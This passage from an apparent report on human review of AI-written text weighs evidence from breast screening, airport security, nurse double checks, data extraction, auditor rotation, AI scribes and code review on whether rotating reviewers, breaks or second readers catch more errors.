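A company can add a second reader, give reviewers breaks or rotate reviewers. Several writers now recommend rotating the people who check AI output. No published trial appears to have compared rotating reviewers of model-written text with fixed ones, so the evidence is indirect and comes from breast screening, airport security, hospital wards, medical research and auditing.

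### Who recommends rotation, and on what grounds

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, wears down the skills that supervision requires. To counter fatigue and "cognitive surrender", in which people stop forming their own judgements, they want employers to enforce breaks, divide long or high-stakes jobs into shifts, and move people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. They point out that scheduled breaks and rotations still work when a supervisor is too tired to notice the need for them. An employer could also order a break or rotation whenever someone misses a planted error. This position paper does not test these measures, but its support for them includes research on rest during monotonous tasks and on boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles.

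In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends countering familiarity by rotating AI reviews among teams and naming an "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors in the checking. He also suggests occasionally bringing in outside experts because they have not grown used to the system.

A third argument for rotation is that it should make overseers more impartial. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate overseers or give them fixed terms, which should make them less likely to side with the system's provider or their own institution.

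Rotation can also weaken responsibility. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, describes Le and Kunz's study *When humans stop thinking*, which used six experiments with more than 1,300 people to examine why employees neglect to check AI output. The main cause was that nobody was clearly accountable for checking. People in closely linked teams also tended to assume that someone else would catch the errors. Le and Kunz suggest rotating oversight where workloads are high, but they also want each check to have a named owner. Reviewers can do both if every decision carries the name of whoever made it, as in the sign-off record for patient 1047.

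Not all regulators ask for rotation. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers should have a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to challenge decisions. It does not mention rotating reviewers.

### Reading order in English breast screening

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 40 women. If both read a batch in the same order, they are most tired when they reach the same women at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy in which one reader worked through the batch backwards.

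The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Past records from eight centres had suggested that opposite orders might reveal one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so the trial practically rules out a benefit as large as the researchers had hoped for. The two readers also didn't disagree more often with opposite orders, as would be expected if a fresh reader had been catching what a tired one missed.

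There may have been no fatigue to correct. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that individual first readers had almost the same odds of finding a cancer in the fortieth woman in a batch as in the first. Over the same stretch, the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Since fewer than 1% of the women had a detected cancer, nearly all of that fall must have been in unnecessary recalls. Readers therefore seemed to become more accurate as they worked through a batch. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the researchers thought batches of up to 60 cases were likely to be beneficial.

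The researchers had not planned these exploratory analyses in advance. If document reviewers warm up in the same way, swapping them every few pages would produce more false alarms, because the current reviewer would always have just started.

The researchers considered several explanations for finding no decline. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the drop in laboratory experiments is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes, so longer sessions might still show a decline. The trial did not record how many breaks readers took. The researchers also cited the psychologist Peter Hancock, who contends that the conditions of vigilance experiments create the decline that the experiments measure.

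Reading mammograms closely resembles element checking in some ways. Cancers were about as rare as the errors in the invented batch of 8,000 elements, and readers spent 30 to 45 seconds on each woman, while people in the CSIRO experiment took 33 seconds to check an answer against three passages. But the mammogram readers were specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year and had their performance audited regularly, whereas document reviewers seldom learn what they missed. The readers also looked directly at the original and had no machine's draft to trust, so the trial is evidence about tiredness but almost none about complacency. It is a good reason not to expect much from rotating reviewers every half hour, but it may not apply to a reviewer who has been comparing listings since morning.

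### Breaks and changes of task

Airport screeners in the European Union normally read X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break. Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger tested this limit in *Why Stop after 20 Minutes?* (2020) by having professional screeners examine baggage images for an hour, with or without breaks. Detection did not fall noticeably over the hour in either group. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez studied the detection of planted images of threats at an Australian airport, and found that it did decline over a stint if bags came through quickly.

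Pace may explain the difference. Document reviewers can usually slow down, so the more reassuring result is more likely to apply to them, unless a filing deadline sets the pace. Screeners also have the advantage of deciding on each bag within seconds, and the machine alerts them immediately when they miss a planted image. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention to doses gets no such alert, so the stable performance of screeners is only weak evidence that document reviewers can do without breaks.

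Changing tasks might substitute for resting. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras tested this in *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (2011) by having 84 people watch for occasional short lines on a screen. Detection declined in most groups, but not among those who twice switched briefly to a memory task. William Helton and Paul Russell disputed the conclusion the next year, after brief interruptions did not reliably prevent the decline in their own experiments. Their *Rest is Best* (2015), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, compared a rest with a switch to other work in the middle of a monotonous watch and found that rest restored performance better.

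These tasks were far simpler than reviewing a document and required no expertise, so they are a poor guide to the size of any benefit. They do suggest that Moreau may not recover by switching from comparing doses to listing facts, since both involve close reading, and that a walk might help her more.

Breaks also take less time than a second reader. In the invented batch of 80 errors, ten minutes of rest after every 50 minutes of work would add 65 hours to one reader's 325. A second reader would add 325 hours and catch 19.2 more errors if all errors were equally visible. To catch as many extra errors per added hour, breaks would have to raise the first reader's detection rate from 60% to about 65%. If 20 of the errors were invisible to both readers, the second would catch only 9.6 more, and breaks would match that hourly rate by raising detection about 2.4 percentage points. None of these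 experiments shows that breaks would improve detection this much in document review.

### What a second reader finds in screening

In medicine, "blinded double reading" means an independent second reading. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms from July 2013 to January 2015.

| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 |
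| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, about 12% of the total. Finding each one took about 1,200 extra readings and led to 6.5 unnecessary recalls. Of the additional women the second reader recalled, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of the women the first reader recalled. This lower rate is expected because the first reader has already found many of the obvious cases.

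A rule for settling disagreements can reduce false alarms. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in the English programme. Among women attending for the first time, first readers wanted to recall 9.57%, but the programme recalled only 7.52% after arbitration. For later appointments, the figures were 3.90% and 3.01%. Two readers with arbitration therefore recalled about a fifth fewer women than the first readers would have alone. A lower recall rate is not necessarily an improvement, because an arbitrator can also wrongly overrule the reader who saw the cancer.

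Second readers are often not fully independent, because they can see the first reader's decision. In the English trial, computer systems hid that decision from the second reader at only 16 of the 46 centres. At the others, readers were told to work independently but could open the patient's record and see the decision. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a similar arrangement in the Netherlands, where second readers tried to avoid seeing the first report before deciding. According to the study, knowing the report may have influenced them.

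Hiding the decision had no obvious effect on cancer detection in England. The detection rate, calculated from the figures Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published, was 0.88% both in the 16 centres and in the other 30. The comparison is crude because the centres were not randomly assigned to blinding and differed in other ways. Many readers who could see the decision may also have followed the instruction not to look at it.

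A second reader is more attractive in document review than in mammogram screening, because a false alarm usually leads to another look at the source instead of further medical tests. However, both mammogram readers start from the original image, while two document reviewers may both be anchored to the same draft. The benefit in screening is therefore stronger evidence for having a second reader work from the source than for having one reread the draft.

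### Double checks of medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. This is similar to an element check, since the nurses compare the drug, the dose and the patient's name with a written order. It also takes a second nurse's time, often during a busy round.

Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020) and found too little good evidence to say that two people prevented more errors than one. An older review, by Zayed Alsulami, Sharon Conroy and Imti Choonara (2012), described one trial with a clear benefit, in which a second nurse reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. At that rate, a hospital needs about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error, which is close to the number of second readings needed to find one extra cancer.

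The weak results may arise because nurses rarely check independently. For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. In 3,296 of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be. Another 231 doses had only a single check, and 36 (1%) had an independent double check.

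Errors were not clearly rarer when nurses did a required double check than when they skipped it. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may well pay more attention when they ask for help with a dose they are unsure about than when they follow a rule, but the two kinds of dose also differed in other ways. The study included only 36 independently checked doses, too few to show what independent checks would achieve.

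Planted errors give a more direct measure. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Amanda Douglass and colleagues assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check drugs singly or together in a simulation. Single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and double checks caught it 100% of the time. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The second difference could be due to chance, but two-thirds of the double checks still missed an error that the nurses could have found by recalculating someone else's figure, which takes more than comparing labels.

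Nurses on a ward check one dose at a time, among patients and interruptions, so their lapses are weak evidence about fatigue during long reading. Their habit of telling each other the answer seems more likely to carry over to document review, since it saves time and feels cooperative. Reviewers who share an office will probably do the same with an awkward paragraph. A company can remedy this more easily than a hospital, because its software can hide the first reader's verdicts until the second has finished.

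### Extracting data twice

Researchers who combine the results of many studies first copy figures from each paper onto a form. To catch mistakes, one person can fill in the form and a second can check it, or both can fill it in separately and then settle the differences. In the first method, the second person checks a completed form, much as a reviewer checks a model's draft. The second method resembles the Glasgow sequence, in which the person answers before seeing the machine's answers.

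Nina Buscemi and colleagues compared having a second person verify extracted data with having two people extract it separately in *Single Data Extraction Generated More Errors than Double Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2006). Verification left about 22% more errors but took 36% less time. The combined results of the studies were similar either way, so many of the extra errors were harmless for that purpose. But when a regulator reads about one patient, there are no other results to average out an error.

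A later trial found less difference between separate extraction and verification. Tianjing Li and colleagues (2019) randomly varied the methods used by 26 pairs of people, each made up of a more experienced and a less experienced person. Separate extraction left errors in 15% of items and verification in 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separate extraction also took longer. In a third arm, software let the first person mark the relevant passage in the paper so that the second could go straight to it, and the error rate was 17%. Showing the checker where the first person had looked did not reduce errors, which adds to the doubts about letting a model choose the passage.

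This is the closest of these settings to document review. People compare short statements with long technical texts, need some expertise, and aren't told straight away when they are wrong. However, errors were far more common than in a good model's draft, so the people in Li's trial had better reason to stay alert. This weakens the case for relying on verification, because a verifier who rarely finds errors may become complacent. In both studies, people also verified another person's work, so the results can't show whether people trust a model more or less than a colleague.

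### Compulsory rotation of auditors

Auditors have the longest experience of rotation on a timescale of years. A company can change its audit firm, or keep the firm and change the partner in charge. The United States requires the lead partner to be replaced after five years. The European Union generally requires large listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, but allows some extensions.

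Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, normally after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues studied the effects in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year. They charged less that year but more than recovered the discount in later fees. The quality of the accounts, judged by how much of the reported profit rested on unusual estimates instead of cash, was lower in the first three years after a change than in later ones. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) studied companies in the United States that changed auditors voluntarily. They also found more risk early on, with fraudulent accounts more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase after long relationships.

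Changing only the partner has produced better results. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang analysed Chinese records of the corrections that auditors demanded before accounts were published. Auditors required more corrections in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last. The new partner may have noticed things that the old one had got used to, and the old partner presumably became more careful because a colleague was about to review the files.

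The number of corrections is a more useful measure for document review than most in this field because it counts errors stopped before publication, though it doesn't count those that remained. A new partner inherits the firm's files and can ask colleagues about the client, while a new firm starts with much less. This may be why rotating partners appears to help and rotating firms appears to do harm, although the studies used different measures in different countries.

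The argument for rotation is weaker in document review than in auditing. Audit clients pay their auditors, and rotation is largely meant to stop auditors from becoming too accommodating. Reviewers of a language model's text have no such tie to the model, so Laux's concern about impartiality applies mainly where the reviewer's employer wants the document out quickly, and a newcomer from the same department would be under the same pressure. But rotation probably loses less knowledge in document review, because a reviewer can learn a trial's listings in weeks, while a large company's accounts take years to understand.

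### How often to bring in a new reviewer

How often to rotate reviewers depends on how quickly they become complacent and how long new ones take to learn. Suppose a new reviewer catches 45% of errors in the first month and 60% in the second, and that this rate then falls by one percentage point a month as they come to trust the model more.

| Invented example | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| New reviewer every 3 months | 54.7% |
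| Every 6 months | 55.8% |
| Every 12 months | 54.2% |
| Every 24 months | 48.8% |

In this example, any rotation interval from three months to a year gives nearly the same result, so a company need not spend much effort on finding the best one. Leaving a reviewer in place for two years is clearly worse. But if reviewers did not become complacent at all, it would be best never to rotate them, because each change would bring a month of poor detection and no benefit. Nobody has published detection rates of this kind for people who review model-written text. A company can estimate its own by planting the same kinds of error for new and long-serving reviewers, though it would need several hundred planted errors per group to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

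When a new version of the model is introduced, a reviewer's familiarity with the old one becomes less useful and could even mislead. An experienced reviewer may know that the old version confused treatment groups and keep looking for that error after the developer has fixed it, while the new version makes different errors. Knowing the sources is still useful, because reviewers still check doses against the dosing listing. A change of model is therefore a good time to change reviewers, provided the new person already knows the documents, perhaps from working on another trial with the same listings.

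The Chinese audits suggest a way to keep some advantages of both. The company can announce the date of the change in advance, keep the departing reviewer's records available, and have the successor recheck a sample of recent documents against the originals before opening those records. This gives the departing reviewer a reason to stay careful until the end, and the successor can form an independent verdict before asking why the departing reviewer reached theirs.

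## Observation of reviewers at work

People at hospitals, scientific publishers and software companies check machine-written work every day, and researchers have studied some of their records. The records cover far more documents than any experiment, and the reviewers had real deadlines and responsibilities. But outside an experiment, nobody usually knows how many errors the drafts contained.

### Visit notes

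In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians rated 356 of these drafts for errors and for the harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

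| Problem in the draft | Notes affected, of 356 | Notes where it risked serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information recorded wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Possible bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the notes had no problem, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another, for a patient with ankle pain, included an instruction to start aspirin, which was not the plan. A less serious error was listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

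The physicians rated notes on their own consultations, usually on the same day. They knew what had happened, but would not have noticed the omission of anything they had forgotten. This may be why they reported slightly fewer serious omissions than serious inventions. When Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare notes with transcripts, serious omissions were more than three times as common as serious false sentences. The two studies also used different software and definitions, so memory may be only part of the explanation.

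The vendor supplied editing data for 960 individual notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If those notes had contained errors as often as the rated ones, about 46 would have entered the medical record with an error, including eight with a serious error. The true numbers are probably lower, because physicians had less reason to edit a good note, but Taylor and colleagues did not report whether the unedited notes were accurate.

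Emergency doctors edited differently in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covers 248 notes. The median draft had 168 words, and the median edit added 50 words and deleted none. Some additions presumably repaired omissions, while others may have recorded examination findings that nobody had said aloud. The doctors may have deleted little because the drafts contained few false statements or because they overlooked the false statements.

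Using an average reading speed, the study estimated that reading all the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note. This leaves no time for comparing the notes with anything else. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A hospital that budgets only for reading will either overestimate how much time the software saves or have reviewers who read the drafts without checking them.

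### Replies to patients' messages

Models can also draft clinicians' replies to patients' messages on a hospital's website. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies. In three studies in working clinics, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the study where they used 17.5%, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both percentages refer to all drafts, that is about one in seven of the drafts they used, close to the share of visit notes that the Davis physicians left unchanged.

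Studies disagree about whether drafts save time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* covers 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, 70 of whom had no drafts. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among the 25 physicians who received drafts first, and from 21 to 22 seconds among those without drafts. It also rose, from 25 to 29 seconds, in a group that apparently had not yet received its drafts, so the drafts may not explain the whole increase. According to Hu and colleagues, the time spent replying did not change, but the replies became longer.

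*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that drafts shifted time from writing to reading:

| Median seconds | Started from a blank reply | Kept at least 10% of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 | 53 |
| Writing the reply | 88 | 74 |
| Total | 157 | 153 |

The difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who started from a draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two columns may have differed in difficulty. The times also don't show whether clinicians spent the extra 19 seconds checking facts in the patient's record or reading more text.

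People can feel less burdened without saving time. In one of the clinic studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians reported less mental load and exhaustion, although they took as long as before. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports inconsistent time savings but a common feeling of reduced burden. A satisfaction survey is therefore an unreliable way for a hospital to find out whether drafts save time, and it is even less informative about whether clinicians check them.

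In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and warned that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), doesn't measure editing time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations, had the models draft replies to several hundred other messages, and compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. The hospital system does not allow the models to answer real patients, so nobody edited these drafts in practice.

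The researchers used two figures to estimate how much editing the drafts would save. With the best commercial model, the drafts contained 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, and 20% of the drafts' content matched the replies. Together, these figures give a score of 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have saved only 24%. The low scores therefore partly reflect how differently clinicians write, and a draft could score badly without containing any errors.

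Clinicians working from a draft may also accept content they would not have written themselves. In a simulation described by Hu and colleagues, six radiation oncologists gave more consistent replies when they worked from drafts. If clinicians generally accept such content, they will edit less than the Dartmouth figures suggest. A hospital could measure the effect by having clinicians answer the same messages with and without a draft.

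The comparison also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Reviewers could easily miss this gap if they checked only the statements in a draft. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The model suggested that she might have to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

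### What an unedited draft means

If a physician changes 2% of a note, the draft may have been good or the physician may have skimmed it. A high figure is equally ambiguous, because someone can rewrite half a note for style and leave the wrong dose in place. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that overall scores for a note don't reveal what changed. Activity logs could help explain a low edit rate:

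| Log | Sign of a careful reader | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Opened the recording or patient record before approving | An open file may go unread |
| Time per element | Spent longer on doses and causes than on names | A long pause may be an interruption |
| Later corrections | Few errors come to light after approval | Errors come to light only if someone looks again |

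Review time is most useful for detecting approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the whole text. At the reading speed implied by the emergency department's estimate, a 168-word note takes about 42 seconds to read, so a doctor who approves it after ten seconds has not read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that the doctor read the note, because a doctor who approves it after two minutes may have been answering the phone. In the third log, which records later corrections, reviewers look better if nobody rereads their documents, so a company should compare corrections only among reviewers whose work gets the same follow-up.

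*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests what else to look for. In the experiment, 77 people completed tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and defend it. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had accepted unusually many or few of the errors.

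While planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. This connection is partly built into the measure, because people who paste a false paragraph without editing it keep its errors. A more informative finding is that some people began by reading only the task page, which for the summary contained the original article. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance, which fits the advice to read the source before the draft.

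Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and revised questions to the chatbot, such as why salt tablets would be useful. They had noticed something odd, but they asked the chatbot about it instead of looking elsewhere, and they tended to accept its answer. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". A company that counted questions to the chatbot as checks would have mistaken these people for careful reviewers.

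Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict overreliance from such behaviour. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so some people may have pasted text to save time rather than because they trusted it. The participants were producing new text and had only their payment at stake. A hospital could use these patterns to decide which reviews to examine more closely, but they would be poor grounds for disciplining a physician.

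### Invented references in scientific papers

Anyone can look up the references in a scientific paper, so failures to check them are publicly visible. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before journal review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

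Software searched for each title in two large databases. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to remove non-academic references and repair badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references go unmatched because they contain formatting errors or the databases don't cover the work. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose. The researchers treat the increase over the earlier level as the share of invented references.

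If 1% of references went unmatched before language models became common and 1.4% do now, then in a million references, about 4,000 of the 14,000 unmatched ones are probably invented. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones. It assumes that ordinary mismatches are as common as before, which might not be true if, for example, authors now cite more obscure works.

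By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented. In the preprint collections, the share was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The shares were higher in fields where the writing showed more signs of language models, which supports the researchers' explanation. The estimate is probably low, because it leaves out citations of real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

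Authors were the first to miss these invented references. Earlier experiments found that models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested, so authors may have removed many before posting their papers. Their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many invented references they started with. The errors were spread over many papers, with few in each, so spot checks are likely to miss them. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, an author who looks up five at random has an 81% chance of missing both.

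Papers with more authors had lower rates of invented material. Co-authors may have caught some of it, but small teams may also differ from large ones in experience or in how they use models.

arXiv moderators screen papers before they appear. Invented references were about 4.5 times as frequent in the papers they rejected as in those they accepted, but 78.8% of the invented references still got through. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a deliberate check would work.

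Journals did not do much better. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after authors, reviewers and editors had worked on the papers. The comparison covers only papers that were eventually published, so it misses any invented references that journals stopped by rejecting papers. The most influential tenth of journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, with no steady trend in between.

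As in court filings, a simple search would have exposed many of these invented references. But searching is becoming less reliable. Google Scholar increasingly lists nonexistent works because other papers cite them, and a reviewer who finds such an entry may conclude that the work is real. Zhao and colleagues' method could lead to the same error, since it accepts a title that several papers cite. A reviewer who opens the paper itself avoids this problem and can also check whether it supports the claim.

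### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

People who review text all day say they lack time. Tate and Yang, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in their comment piece *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. They report that someone with little knowledge of a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They say the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

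Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover among these experts. They warn that companies may replace those who leave with junior staff who trust the model more and approve its text faster. This would be unplanned rotation, with each change of reviewer lowering the detection rate. The article gives no figures for turnover, errors or the number of organisations the researchers spoke with, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

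Software companies have better figures because their systems record who reviewed each code change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as much to review.

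| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed work. The fall from 89% to 68% understates the increase in code that no human reviews. If the 89% still applied in early 2025, the number of unreviewed changes had grown about ninefold by April 2026.

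The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. The researchers see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught the errors. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals and bug fixes misses many defects, including those that make code harder to maintain. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to approve them, so they were not neglecting AI-written changes in particular.

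*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar decline in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI. The paper suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, but automated reviewers may also have left them less to comment on. The share of changes that people reviewed was about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

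In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of the code reviewers surveyed considered careless AI-written submissions from newcomers a problem, though most of them called it minor. Some companies have decided human review is no longer worth the delay. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review their code.

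That choice would be riskier with documents. Programmers can run automatic tests, and a faulty program often fails in a way that someone notices. A wrong dose in a safety narrative causes no such failure, so if a company cut back its reviews and then saw few corrections, that would be little evidence that its documents were accurate.

### Corrections without a count of the errors

A fall in the number of corrections can mean that the model has improved or that reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose a hospital's reviewers correct 30 errors in March and 15 in September. If the drafts contained 50 errors in March and 25 in September, the reviewers caught 60% both times, and ten errors remained in September. If the drafts contained 50 errors in both months, the detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, and 35 errors remained in September.

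To tell these apart, someone has to know which errors were in the drafts. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Measuring that reduction requires finding the errors both before and after review. Hospitals could have a second person compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings, without seeing the physician's edits. The second person will also miss some errors, but planting errors in the drafts avoids this problem.

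Even if the hospital measured a fall in the detection rate, it would not know the cause, because between March and September it may have changed its model, lost experienced staff and received more patients. To find out whether a new procedure helps, it could introduce the procedure for a random half of its reviewers and count the errors each half misses. The message-draft trial with 122 physicians had a comparison group but did not count missed errors. The Davis pilot counted errors in the drafts, but it had no comparison group and did not check how many errors remained after the physicians' edits.
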